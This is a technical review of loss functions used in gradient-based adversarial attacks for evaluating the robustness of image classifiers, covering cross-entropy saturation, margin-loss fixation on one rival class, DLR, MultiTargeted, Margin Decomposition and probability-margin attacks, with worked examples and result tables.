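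*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied a defended model's logits by 10 to get past its apparent robustness. The paper attributes the benefit to a stronger gradient, but multiplication also changes the gradient's direction. If the rival leads eight other wrong classes by 0.2 logits, it has 13 per cent of the wrong-class probability. Multiplying by 10 raises that share to 48 per cent, which brings the cross-entropy step much closer to a margin step.

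### Cross-entropy with a fixed gap

Yu and Xu choose a new scale for every image at every step. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is cross-entropy on the logits

z · T / Δ

where Δ is the current gap between the two largest logits and T is about 1. The largest logit then always leads by T, which prevents underflow. The code treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, with two classes, the rescaled gap would be fixed at T and its gradient would be zero.

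The tests covered 40 networks and used 100 steps with momentum and a step size that shrank steadily from twice the budget. The rescaled loss gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 40. On the 19 CIFAR-10 networks with an l∞ budget, its robust accuracy was a median of 0.8 points lower than the margin loss's. The table shows five of these 19 networks, and its last column gives the lowest accuracy from RobustBench's attacks, which need far more computation.

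| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation, WRN-70-16 | 67.27 | 65.23 | 65.32 | 64.46 | 64.20 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| Atzmon | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |

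On the Atzmon network, the repair removed cross-entropy's 39-point disadvantage relative to the margin loss, so the scale of the logits explains essentially all of the failure there.

Underflow can't explain the improvement on the TRADES and hypersphere networks, whose gaps are below 10 and below 1 respectively. Yu and Xu attribute the improvement to rounding errors, which they find are smallest when the rescaled gap is near 1, but they also report that ordinary PGD found nearly the same robustness in half, single and double precision. If rounding were the main problem, double precision should have helped. Even at a gap of 10, the rounding error in 1 − p_y is only about 0.1 per cent in single precision, too little to change the sign of many gradient entries.

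A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes the relative weight of each wrong class. Suppose a second wrong class is 0.5 logits behind the rival. Ordinary cross-entropy always gives it 61 per cent of the rival's weight. The rescaled loss with T = 1 gives it 90 per cent when the gap is 5 and less than 1 per cent when the gap is 0.1. The rescaled loss therefore spreads weight across many classes when the attack is far from causing an error and concentrates it on the rival when the attack gets close.

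Yu and Xu's plot of the true class's lead fits this explanation. On images where only the rescaled loss succeeded, the lead quickly fell close to zero with ordinary cross-entropy but never went negative, while with the rescaled loss it fell smoothly below zero.

### The 2025 error analysis

Yu and colleagues later derived the best value of T instead of choosing it by experiment. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, they bound the relative error in the margin part of the gradient by

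ε_max / ( c · (1 − p_y) · |∇(z_k − z_y)| ), with c = T/Δ

Here ε_max is the largest rounding error of the number format, 2⁻²³ for single precision, and p_y is the probability after rescaling. The network determines the last factor, so the best T maximizes c(1 − p_y). A larger T increases c but also makes the network more confident, which reduces 1 − p_y.

With two classes, the best T satisfies T = 1 + exp(−T), which gives about 1.28. With ten classes, it is about 2.1 when the other nine have equal logits. In general, the best T depends on all the logits, so the T-MIFPE loss recalculates it at every step and uses a separate formula once the attack has succeeded.

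T-MIFPE, which chooses the scale T to minimise a bound on rounding error, performed about as well as a fixed T of 1. It lowered robust accuracy by a further 0 to 0.19 points on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an l∞ budget, and was slightly weaker on the two ImageNet networks. If rounding error caused most of the original loss's weakness on these networks, minimising the bound should have made more difference.

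T-MIFPE, a repaired form of cross-entropy, gave lower robust accuracy than the margin loss on 29 of the 30 networks in the 2025 comparison. On the other, the Atzmon network, robust accuracy was 40.07 per cent with the margin loss and 40.12 per cent with T-MIFPE. However, the 2025 results for cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR match the 2023 results to the last digit, although the 2025 paper describes a different step-size schedule. Yu and colleagues probably reused the old numbers, so small differences in the 2025 table may come from the schedule.

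### An attack without the sign step

An error in the attack code can also make cross-entropy fail when its gradient is small but not zero. Tramèr and colleagues examined a 2019 method for detecting adversarial examples. In its published tests, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time with cross-entropy and over 32 per cent with the margin loss. They found the size of this difference suspicious and read the code. It multiplied the gradient by the step size and added the result to the image, without first taking the gradient's sign or normalising it.

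The size of the gradient then determines how far the image moves. Tramèr and colleagues report that the cross-entropy gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller when the network is confident but can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. The margin gradient usually varies by no more than a factor of ten. With a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of length 10⁻⁵, 100 steps move the image by at most 10⁻⁵, a ten-thousandth of the budget.

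The difference in success rates therefore came from the gradient's size, not its direction. Taking the gradient's sign would have fixed this, but it doesn't help with underflow, where the gradient is zero and so is its sign. The defence's creators told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left the sign out intentionally. The detector used the same procedure, counting the steps needed to change a prediction as a measure of distance from the decision boundary, so the omission probably weakened the defence as well as the attack.

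### How to diagnose a large difference

The first check is whether the attack changes the image at all. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the security-testing library SecML-Torch, shows a PGD attack that leaves robust accuracy at 100 per cent. It suggests two possible causes, a step size that is too small or a gradient of zero, and measures the gradient's norm to tell which applies. The step size is a plausible cause because the tutorial's printed update rule, like the faulty code above, does not take the sign of the gradient.

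An evaluator should then count the exact zeros in each loss's gradient on correctly classified images. Some pixels may not affect the network's output, so the margin loss's count provides a baseline. If cross-entropy has many more zeros, underflow is the likely cause. The evaluator should also check the derivative for the true class's logit, because it can be zero while the pixel gradient looks normal when the logit gap is between about 17 and 103.

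The next test is to repeat the cross-entropy attack with the logits divided or multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000. If robust accuracy falls sharply as the zero gradients disappear, underflow is the likely cause. With more than two classes, a change of a few percentage points is harder to interpret, because rescaling also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes in the gradient.

Even a clean gradient count doesn't rule out gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable models that strongly resisted gradient attacks, although checks found no numerical anomalies. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), a model that resisted standard gradient attacks had near-zero accuracy under APGD with the DLR loss. The standard attacks had therefore missed adversarial examples, but explaining why would require a gradient count.

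If the margin loss finds many more adversarial examples than cross-entropy, the cross-entropy result overstated the model's robustness, because each example is a real error within the perturbation budget. The model may still be partly robust. The Atzmon network kept about 40 per cent accuracy under the margin loss, while the Pang network kept almost none.

Agreement between the two losses does not show that either result is accurate. Croce and Hein tested a defence that uses an activation function that makes the network's output jump as the input changes. APGD reduced its accuracy to 32.38 per cent with cross-entropy and 32.09 per cent with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the cross-entropy gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the defence to 0.16 per cent.

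## When does the margin loss mislead the attack?

The margin loss can mislead an attack even when its gradient has no rounding errors. Antoniou and colleagues found it the most reliable single loss on average, but weaker than cross-entropy on some networks. Its gradient targets only one wrong class at a time, and the attack may be unable to reach that class within the allowed perturbation. The gradient is also the sum of two logit terms, which can push the image in opposite directions.

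### A rival that cannot catch up

Suppose a linear model takes two pixels, each of which the attacker may change by up to 1. The logits start at (2, 1, 0.8). Class 1 is the true class, and its logit doesn't depend on the pixels. The gradient is (0.3, −0.3) for the class 2 logit and (0, 1.3) for the class 3 logit. The class 2 logit starts closer to the true class's logit but can rise only to 1.6, whereas the class 3 logit can reach 2.1.

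Class 2 is the rival, so the margin attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second. Each step also reduces class 3's logit, so class 2 remains the rival and the attack never targets class 3, the class that could win. Cross-entropy weights class 2 by 0.55 and class 3 by 0.45. Its gradient is (0.16, 0.42), so the cross-entropy attack raises both pixels.

| | Start | After margin steps | After cross-entropy steps |
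|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Logits | (2, 1, 0.8) | (2, 1.6, −0.5) | (2, 1.0, 2.1) |
| Margin m | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Prediction | correct | correct | wrong |

From a uniformly random start in the square, the margin attack succeeds about 44 per cent of the time and the cross-entropy attack about 90 per cent. Two random starts raise the margin attack's chance of success to 68 per cent, and ten raise it above 99 per cent. But restarts work only if enough starting points make class 3 the rival.

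Gowal and colleagues measured how often the margin loss misleads PGD in random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. They drew a million classifiers and gave PGD two random starts on each. When an adversarial example existed, PGD found one 96.16 per cent of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but succeeded only 92.39 per cent of the time when just one was. With more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. Robust networks should therefore be more exposed to this failure, since good training leaves few wrong classes within reach.

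### When the rival keeps changing

In a linear model, a change of rival between steps does not harm the attack. A step never reduces the current rival's score relative to the true class, and another class becomes the rival only by scoring higher, so the margin cannot fall.

When a network's logits are curved functions of the input, large steps can make the attack cycle between the same points. Suppose a single pixel x may change by up to 0.5, the true logit is fixed at 0.9, and the two wrong logits are 1 − 4(x + 0.3)² and 1 − 4(x − 0.3)². At x = −0.5, the first wrong logit is the larger of the two, at 0.84, and it increases as x increases. A step of 1 moves the pixel to x = 0.5, where the second wrong logit is the larger, at 0.84, and increases as x decreases. The next step returns the pixel to −0.5, and the cycle repeats. A first step of 0.2 would have reached −0.3, where the first wrong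 logit is 1 and the classifier errs.

The attack takes the same steps with cross-entropy in this example, so the cycling is due more to the step size than to the loss. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, and Croce and Hein included a rule for halving it partly to break such cycles.

### Attacking the wrong classes separately

The remedy for fixation on one rival is to stop letting the current logits choose the class. Gowal and colleagues proposed MultiTargeted, which runs PGD once for each wrong class t and increases

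z_t − z_y

throughout that run. The largest margin within the budget equals the largest value that any of these differences can reach, so nothing is lost by searching for them one at a time. In the example above, the run for class 2 ends at −0.4 and the run for class 3 at 0.1, which is a success. For a linear model, each difference has a constant gradient, so a single run finds its maximum from any start. With K classes, K − 1 runs therefore always find the best attack, provided each run has enough steps to cross the budget.

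MultiTargeted needs more computation as the number of classes grows. At 100 steps per run, it needs 900 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10 and 99,900 on ImageNet, compared with 100 for one ordinary run. Gowal and colleagues therefore also tested a version that targets only the wrong classes with the largest logits.

With 180,000 gradient computations per image for each attack, MultiTargeted reduced robust accuracy slightly further than ordinary PGD: to 44.05 per cent rather than 44.51 on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and to 53.07 per cent rather than 53.70 on a TRADES network. PGD's loss, optimiser and step size were tuned for each network, while MultiTargeted's settings were kept fixed. The gains are small because ordinary PGD had 180 random starts in which to find a better rival class.

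On ImageNet, ordinary PGD made a network with extra denoising layers look more robust than a standard one, while MultiTargeted found the two about equally robust. The denoising network better resists attacks aimed at randomly chosen classes, so Gowal and colleagues suggest that it has fewer reachable wrong classes, which would make ordinary PGD less effective against it.

MNIST was an exception, with ordinary PGD slightly stronger than MultiTargeted. With 1.8 million gradient computations per image, PGD left 88.21 per cent accuracy and MultiTargeted left 88.43 per cent. Gowal and colleagues found that this network behaves much less linearly near the data than the CIFAR-10 networks do. The loss can then have several separate peaks for the same wrong class, and using restarts on hopeless classes leaves fewer for the promising one. On a smaller, more linear MNIST network, MultiTargeted did better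 than PGD with the same amount of computation.

### Choosing a few classes

The minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues needs even less computation. It ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the unaltered image and targets the top three or five in order, stopping at the first success. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent and running time in seconds for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

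| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss, 20 steps | 49.95 | 62 | 25.60 | 64 |
| Top three classes, 20 steps each | 46.69 | 126 | 22.98 | 91 |
| Top five classes, 20 steps each | 46.34 | 182 | 22.72 | 137 |
| Top nine classes, 100 steps each | 46.11 | 1,421 | 22.53 | 746 |
| AutoAttack, targeted version | 46.12 | 5,970 | 22.53 | 2,967 |

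On CIFAR-10, attacking three classes takes only about twice as long as one margin run, because roughly half the images drop out after the first class.

Part of the improvement comes from the step size. The minimum-margin attack in the table adapts its steps, while the margin attack uses a fixed one. Gao and colleagues give that fixed step as a quarter of the budget, but the CIFAR-10 result is identical to their result for a step of 0.003, about a tenth of the budget. In a separate test, every attack used 20 fixed steps of 2/255. Accuracy was 48.48 per cent with the margin loss, 46.92 per cent with three classes and 46.43 per cent with all nine. Focusing on one rival class therefore accounts for about two points on this network, and using three classes recovers most of that difference.

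Extra gradient computations don't explain that gain. Three runs of 10 steps used at most 30 computations per image and left 47.02 per cent accuracy, while the best margin result in the same tests used 40 and left 48.45 per cent.

The ranking is imperfect because the most probable wrong class on the original image isn't always the easiest to reach. When Gao and colleagues ranked the classes on an image that PGD had already altered, the three-class attack with fixed steps improved from 48.23 to 47.92 per cent, close to the 47.81 per cent from targeting all nine classes. They still recommend ranking the classes on the original image, which needs no extra computation.

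The advantage of attacking each class separately grew with the budget. On the ResNet-18, attacking all nine classes separately beat the plain margin loss by 0.86 points at 4/255, 2.14 at 8/255 and 2.94 at 12/255. With a larger budget, the attack can reach more classes, and an early choice of rival class can do more harm.

The same test also supports the idea that a small budget helps cross-entropy relative to the margin loss, which may explain their near tie on ImageNet. Cross-entropy was 0.16 points stronger at 4/255, but the margin loss was 1.19 points stronger at 8/255 and 1.68 at 12/255. On a wide residual network, cross-entropy was stronger by 0.32 and 0.20 points at the two smaller budgets, and the margin loss was stronger by 0.52 at the largest.

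### When one logit dominates the gradient

Attacking every class does not help if the gradient of z_t − z_y points in the wrong direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can happen. The gradient is the sum of ∇z_t, which raises the rival logit, and −∇z_y, which lowers the true-class logit. If these terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one and moves against the other.

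Their illustration uses one input and two classes. The numbers below are one possible choice for it, where the input may move by up to 2.

| | x = −2 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class's logit | 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Rival's logit | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Margin | 0.5 | −1 | −0.2 |

At x = 0, the true logit has a slope of −0.9 and the rival's logit a slope of −0.5. The margin (rival minus true) therefore has a slope of +0.4, and the attack moves right, where both logits fall. It stops at x = 2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that only raised the rival's logit would move left and succeed, although the true logit rises in that direction before falling to 0.5.

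The sum of the two logit terms is the correct local gradient of the margin even when one term is larger than the other, and in a two-class linear model it always leads to the best attack. The imbalance misleads the attack when curvature makes the progress from the larger term run out further along the path. Switching to cross-entropy doesn't help, because with two classes its gradient has the same direction.

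Ma and colleagues measure the effect with a gradient imbalance ratio. They consider only the pixels where ∇z_k and −∇z_y have opposite signs and split them according to which term is larger. For each group, they add up the absolute values of the combined gradient, giving r_1 where the rival's term dominates and r_2 where the true class's term does. The ratio is

max( r_1 / r_2, r_2 / r_1 )

A ratio of 1 means that neither term dominates overall. For example, suppose ∇z_k is (0.1, −0.2, 0.5) and −∇z_y is (−0.4, 0.8, −0.2). The true class's term dominates the first two pixels, where the sums are −0.3 and 0.6, and the rival's term dominates the third, where the sum is 0.3. The absolute values of these sums total 0.9 for the true class's term and 0.3 for the rival's, so the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3.

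A high ratio is a sign that an attack may overstate robustness, but it doesn't measure by how much. A network trained with MART had a higher ratio than two of the defences that the improved attack damaged most, yet it was 11 and 34 points more robust than those two. The ratio describes the attack's starting point and can change within a few steps.

A more direct test is an attack that only raises the rival class's logit. Ma and colleagues found this attack weaker than the full margin loss on a network with standard adversarial training, as expected, since it leaves out half the objective. On four other defences it was stronger, so adding the true class's term made the attack worse.

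### The Margin Decomposition attack

Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition attack uses the two terms separately before combining them. For the first 20 steps, it either raises the rival class's logit or lowers the true class's, alternating from one restart to the next. For the remaining 80 steps, it increases the full margin. In both stages, the step size starts at twice the budget and falls to zero along a cosine curve.

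They tested 17 CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255 and counted a defence as susceptible if the new attack beat the best of four other untargeted attacks by more than two points. Six defences met this criterion, and the table gives their robust accuracy, with a TRADES network for comparison.

| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | APGD, DLR | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 52.87 | 45.07 |
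| Feature Scattering | 69.35 | 69.56 | 51.82 | 42.16 |
| Bilateral | 61.20 | 61.50 | 46.36 | 39.39 |
| Sensible | 60.61 | 60.68 | 50.54 | 39.91 |
| MMA | 47.96 | 48.10 | 46.39 | 43.82 |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36 | 50.15 | 20.57 | 17.32 |
| TRADES | 54.98 | 55.07 | 53.66 | 52.74 |

The usual checks for gradient masking did not detect the four worst cases. PGD beat a one-step attack on all of them, an attack with an unlimited budget succeeded on every image, and 100,000 random perturbations per image found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Restarts also helped little. On 1,000 images, 100 restarts of 400 steps each still left 70.70 per cent accuracy on Adversarial Interpolation and 64.10 per cent on Feature Scattering.

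The gains over the margin loss in this table are probably too large, though. Croce and Hein attacked what appears to be the same Feature Scattering network, since its architecture and unattacked accuracy match. Their PGD with the margin loss left 55.30 per cent accuracy with a step of a quarter of the budget and 48.59 per cent with a step of twice the budget. The latter is 21 points below the margin result in the table and only about 6 points above Margin Decomposition. For Adversarial Interpolation, PGD with the margin loss and large steps left 57.87 per cent, about 13 points above Margin Decomposition. Large steps therefore account for much of the gain in the table, and separating the two terms accounts for at most the rest.

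Step size also makes it hard to tell whether attacking each class separately is enough. With 100 small steps per class and five restarts, Ma and colleagues found that MultiTargeted left 66.30 per cent accuracy on Adversarial Interpolation and 57.51 per cent on Bilateral. A version of Margin Decomposition that also attacks each class reduced these to 37.54 and 37.03 per cent. Targeted DLR did almost as well, at 37.53 and 38.55 per cent, but both of these attacks begin with large steps. Running MultiTargeted with the same step schedule would show how much the loss itself matters.

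Three of the six susceptible defences use label smoothing, which trains the network to give some probability to every wrong class. Ma and colleagues argue that this evens out the wrong logits and shrinks their gradients, so the true class's term dominates. They trained the same architecture with and without it:

| Training | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
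| Adversarial | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Label smoothing seemed to raise the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by almost six points under PGD, but the whole gain disappeared under the stronger attack. This is good evidence that label smoothing can inflate robustness estimates, but weaker evidence about the margin loss, because PGD used cross-entropy here. Making the wrong classes' logits more equal also spreads cross-entropy's gradient over many classes, which weakens that attack even without an imbalance between the two margin terms.

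Recent networks show no failure of this size. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Margin Decomposition lowered robust accuracy below that of margin PGD by a median of about 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on ImageNet. They ran it with a single start, so its first stage used only one of the two terms. If the code numbers restarts from one, as the published algorithm does, that term was the true class's logit, and the attack never tried raising the rival's logit alone. The gains may therefore come mostly from the step schedule.

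### How DLR changes the direction

As a formula, Croce and Hein's DLR loss is

DLR = m / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For a correctly classified image it lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive when the classifier errs. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves it unchanged, just as rescaling them does.

It did far better than the margin loss on a few defences. The table gives robust accuracy for PGD without momentum at two step sizes, and for APGD. The two Bilateral networks are by Wang and Zhang and differ from the one that Ma and colleagues tested.

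| Network | Margin, ε/4 | DLR, ε/4 | Margin, 2ε | DLR, 2ε | Margin, APGD | DLR, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, second network | 65.86 | 49.01 | 56.71 | 35.15 | 63.8 | 36.6 |
| Bilateral, first network | 58.42 | 53.79 | 52.56 | 38.23 | 54.7 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 66.61 | 56.77 | 57.87 | 46.72 | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| Sensible | 55.90 | 51.41 | 50.26 | 48.09 | 53.0 | 48.4 |
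| Feature Scattering | 55.30 | 54.73 | 48.59 | 46.57 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Atzmon | 40.28 | 51.99 | 42.30 | 44.62 | 40.0 | 44.5 |

Croce and Hein report that the margin loss is up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, comparing the best result for each loss over all the PGD variants and APGD. The 21-point gap is on the second Bilateral network, where both losses did best with the largest step. Gaps under a single attack can be larger. With APGD, the margin loss was about 27 points worse than DLR on the same network. With a step of a tenth of the budget, it was 17 points better on the Atzmon network, at 40.37 per cent against 57.45.

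The margin loss would have a better APGD average than DLR in Croce and Hein's comparison, by roughly 0.6 points, without the five networks in this table on which DLR wins.

All five come from training methods on Ma and colleagues' list of susceptible defences, and DLR's gradient suggests why. For a correctly classified image, let c be the class with the third-largest logit and let

r = (z_y − z_k) / (z_y − z_c)

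This is the rival's distance from the true class as a fraction of the third class's distance. Differentiating DLR gives

∇DLR = [ ∇z_k − (1 − r) ∇z_y − r ∇z_c ] / (z_y − z_c)

The margin loss subtracts the true class's logit gradient from the rival's, whereas DLR subtracts a blend of the true class's gradient and the third class's, with weight r on the third class. If the logits are 2, 0.1 and 0, then r is 0.95 and the true class has only 5 per cent of the blend, so the DLR attack mainly raises the rival's logit relative to the third class's. As the rival's logit approaches the true class's, r falls towards zero and the DLR direction approaches that of the margin loss.

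Label smoothing encourages the wrong logits to be nearly equal. When they are, DLR gives almost no weight at the start of the attack to the term that Ma and colleagues found harmful. This would explain why DLR helps on their susceptible defences, though confirming it would require measuring r along the attack's path.

DLR does not stop the attack from fixating on one rival class, and it can make the problem worse. In the linear example at the start of this section, r is 0.83 and DLR's direction is (0.3, −1.38). The attack takes the same steps as under the margin loss and still fails, and the gradient now includes a term that lowers the logit of class 3, the only class that could win.

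Attacking classes separately should therefore help DLR a great deal, and it does. Croce and Hein's targeted version uses z_t − z_y as the numerator and changes the denominator to the largest logit minus the average of the third and fourth largest. They compared nine targets with five restarts of the untargeted loss. The targeted version found more adversarial examples on almost every CIFAR and ImageNet network, and its largest gain was 12.48 points, on the Sensible network. It used 900 steps per image and the untargeted version used 500, but that difference alone rarely has so large an effect. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually better, as in Gowal and colleagues' comparison.

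The DLR loss's denominator seems to weaken targeted attacks on ordinary robust networks. Gao and colleagues ran 20-step targeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with several ways of rescaling the logit difference. The plain difference succeeded on 5,219 images and the DLR version on 5,078. DLR failed on 143 of the images where the plain difference succeeded, and succeeded on only two others.

### Why the scale of the logits is not the reason

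Researchers often attribute DLR's advantage to its scale invariance. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* cites Croce and Hein's view that the margin loss can fail badly on networks with exceptionally large logits.

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant cannot cause such a failure. It changes the length of the margin's gradient but not its direction, so PGD and APGD produce exactly the same images as before. The images can differ only if the margin loss is clipped, because κ doesn't scale with the logits, or if the numbers are too extreme for the computer to represent accurately.

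DLR's advantage under sign steps must therefore come from the way its denominator changes with the image, or from numerical effects at extreme values. If the code treated the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient, DLR and the margin loss would give the same sign step from any given image.

The results also contradict the scale explanation. The margin loss beats DLR on the Atzmon network, which has very large logit gaps. *Exploring Misclassifications* tested a network by Jin and Rinard whose logits are close to zero. APGD reduced its accuracy to 47.78 per cent with the margin loss and 21.33 per cent with DLR, a larger gap than the 21 points that Croce and Hein report. Small logits alone would not change the direction of the margin loss's gradient. The network never gave any class a probability above 0.51, which suggests that its logits are closely spaced, so the blend in DLR's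 gradient is a more plausible reason for the gap.

### Networks whose output jumps

No choice of logit loss helps when the gradients of the network's logits with respect to its input are uninformative. The gradients of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR are all weighted sums of these logit gradients, so changing the loss changes only the weights.

The clearest case is the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which uses an activation function that makes the model's output jump. The gradients describe the output only up to the next jump, which may be much closer than the end of the attack's step. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD left about 32 per cent accuracy with either cross-entropy or the margin loss, and 31.27 per cent with DLR. Targeted DLR left 32.34 per cent, so choosing other classes didn't help. FAB, which uses logit gradients to look for the nearest decision boundary, didn't break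 any images.

Square Attack did much better using only the network's outputs. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that improve its objective. With 5,000 trials per image, it reduced accuracy to 20.44 per cent. With up to 10,000 trials and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0 per cent on a sample of 500 images. An evaluator who compared only gradient attacks would have overestimated the network's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points with each of the three losses, and the three results would have been within about one point of each other.

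## Which changes to the margin loss make the attack stronger?

The margin loss uses only one wrong class at a time, and most attempts to improve it let the other classes influence the attack for part of the run. Some change the formula, while others switch losses partway through. Both strengthen the attack with almost no extra computation, but switching has produced larger gains.

### A margin between probabilities

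Xie and colleagues replace the logits in the margin with probabilities:

L = p_k − p_y

Here k is again the rival class. The class with the higher logit always has the higher probability, so L is positive exactly when the logit margin is, and the change affects only the path the attack takes.

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇(p_k − p_y) = p_k ∇log p_k + p_y ∇(−log p_y)

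These are the gradients of a cross-entropy attack targeted at the rival and of ordinary, untargeted cross-entropy, each weighted by a probability. The logit margin's gradient is their unweighted sum:

∇m = ∇log p_k + ∇(−log p_y)

Combining the two equations shows what the weights do:

∇(p_k − p_y) = p_k ∇m + (p_y − p_k) ∇CE

The probability margin therefore mixes the margin gradient with the cross-entropy gradient, in proportions that change during the run. While the true class is far ahead, every wrong class influences the step. As the rival catches up, the weight on the cross-entropy gradient, p_y − p_k, falls to zero and only the margin gradient remains. When the true class has probability 0.87 and the rival 0.12, the rival's influence relative to the other wrong classes is 2.3 times what it is under cross-entropy. At 0.40 and 0.30, it is 11 times.

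The mixture can still fail in the same way as the margin loss. In the linear example where class 2 was the rival but only class 3 could overtake the true class, the attack needed to raise the second pixel. The two parts of the gradient almost cancel, leaving −0.002 for that pixel and 0.09 for the first. The sign step turns −0.002 into a full step down, and the attack fails as it did with the logit margin.

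On all of Xie and colleagues' 29 robust networks, PGD lowered robust accuracy more with the probability margin than with cross-entropy, the logit margin or DLR. The gap between the probability margin and the strongest of the other three losses ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points, with a median of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet.

The probability margin's lead tends to be largest where cross-entropy and the logit margin perform about equally well, as they do on most of the ImageNet networks. A mixture of the two has little to gain from cross-entropy when cross-entropy is much weaker. Within CIFAR-100, the lead was largest, at 0.88 points, on the network where the two losses were closest (1.1 points apart). It was 0.24 and 0.15 points on the two networks where they were more than 4 points apart.

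The full Probability Margin Attack (PMA) adds the two-stage plan and step schedule of Margin Decomposition. With a single start, the published algorithm lowers p_y for the first 25 steps and raises p_k − p_y for the other 75. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the cross-entropy gradient, so the first stage takes the same sign steps as a cross-entropy attack.

The table shows how far each attack's robust accuracy was above AutoAttack's, as a median over the networks. All three attacks in the table use 100 steps.

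| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, logit margin | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| PGD, probability margin | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| PMA | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On the CIFAR datasets, the two-stage plan contributed more than the change from logits to probabilities did.

PMA takes no longer to run than ordinary PGD. On 10,000 web photographs and the Swin-B network, it took 718 seconds, compared with 742 for PGD with the logit margin and 22,328 for AutoAttack. PMA reduced the network's accuracy to 16.64 per cent, close to AutoAttack's 16.54, in about 3 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues write that PMA surpassed AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but in their results it beat AutoAttack by 0.03 points on two of them and tied on the third.

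Multiplying p_k by a constant changes the balance between the two gradients. A constant of 0.75, which gives cross-entropy more weight, made PGD up to 0.13 points stronger on three ImageNet networks. A constant of 1.5 made it about 0.4 points weaker. This fits the idea that the influence of the other wrong classes makes the attack stronger.

### Does saturation come back?

Computing the margin from probabilities instead of logits brings back the rounding failure that affects cross-entropy. When the true class is far enough ahead, p_k and the cross-entropy gradient both round to zero, so the probability margin has no gradient.

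The gap between probabilities performed poorly as a loss in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, but their objective balanced it against a distance term, which PGD does not have. Adversarially trained networks also seldom have gaps large enough for rounding to matter.

Xie and colleagues did not test the probability margin on a network known to saturate, such as the one used by Atzmon and colleagues. Their closest case is the CIFAR-10 network labelled "Mixing", where cross-entropy was much weaker than the logit margin. The probability margin did as well as the logit margin on this network, so whatever weakened cross-entropy did not affect the probability margin. An evaluator can guard against saturation with the same checks as for cross-entropy. Rescaling the logits, as Yu and Xu do, should also work.

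### A relaxation term that fades

The probability margin was not new in 2025. In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, made it part of their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA). They were concerned that the first few steps can commit an attack to a region without adversarial examples. GAMA therefore adds a reward for moving the network's output away from its output on the original image x:

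L = p_k − p_y + λ Σ_j (p_j(x′) − p_j(x))²

The weight λ falls linearly to zero during the run, so the last steps increase only the probability margin. Antoniou and colleagues report that in the published code, λ starts at 50 and reaches zero after a quarter of the steps.

A one-dimensional example in the paper shows the purpose of the extra term. The function 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)² has a low peak of 1 at x = −1 and a high peak of about 5.8 near x = 1.4. Small uphill steps from x = −2 stop at the low peak. Adding (x + 2)² makes the function keep rising past that point. Once the search has passed the dip between the peaks, the extra term can fade and the search settles on the high peak.

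In a network, the extra term has the gradient

2λ Σ_j (p_j(x′) − p_j(x)) ∇p_j

The term weighted by λ pushes each class's probability further in the direction it has already moved, which Sriramanan and colleagues compare to momentum. With λ = 50, a class whose probability has risen by 0.05 gets a weight of 5, compared with the rival's weight of 1 in the margin. The early steps can therefore favour a wrong class whose probability is rising quickly but which is not yet the rival.

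On the original image, the extra term and its gradient are both zero, an objection that a reviewer raised in the paper's published NeurIPS 2020 reviews. Under the formula above, GAMA avoids this problem by starting from an image with random noise of size ε in every pixel value. However, the printed algorithm measures the change from the noisy starting image, so the term has no effect on the first step.

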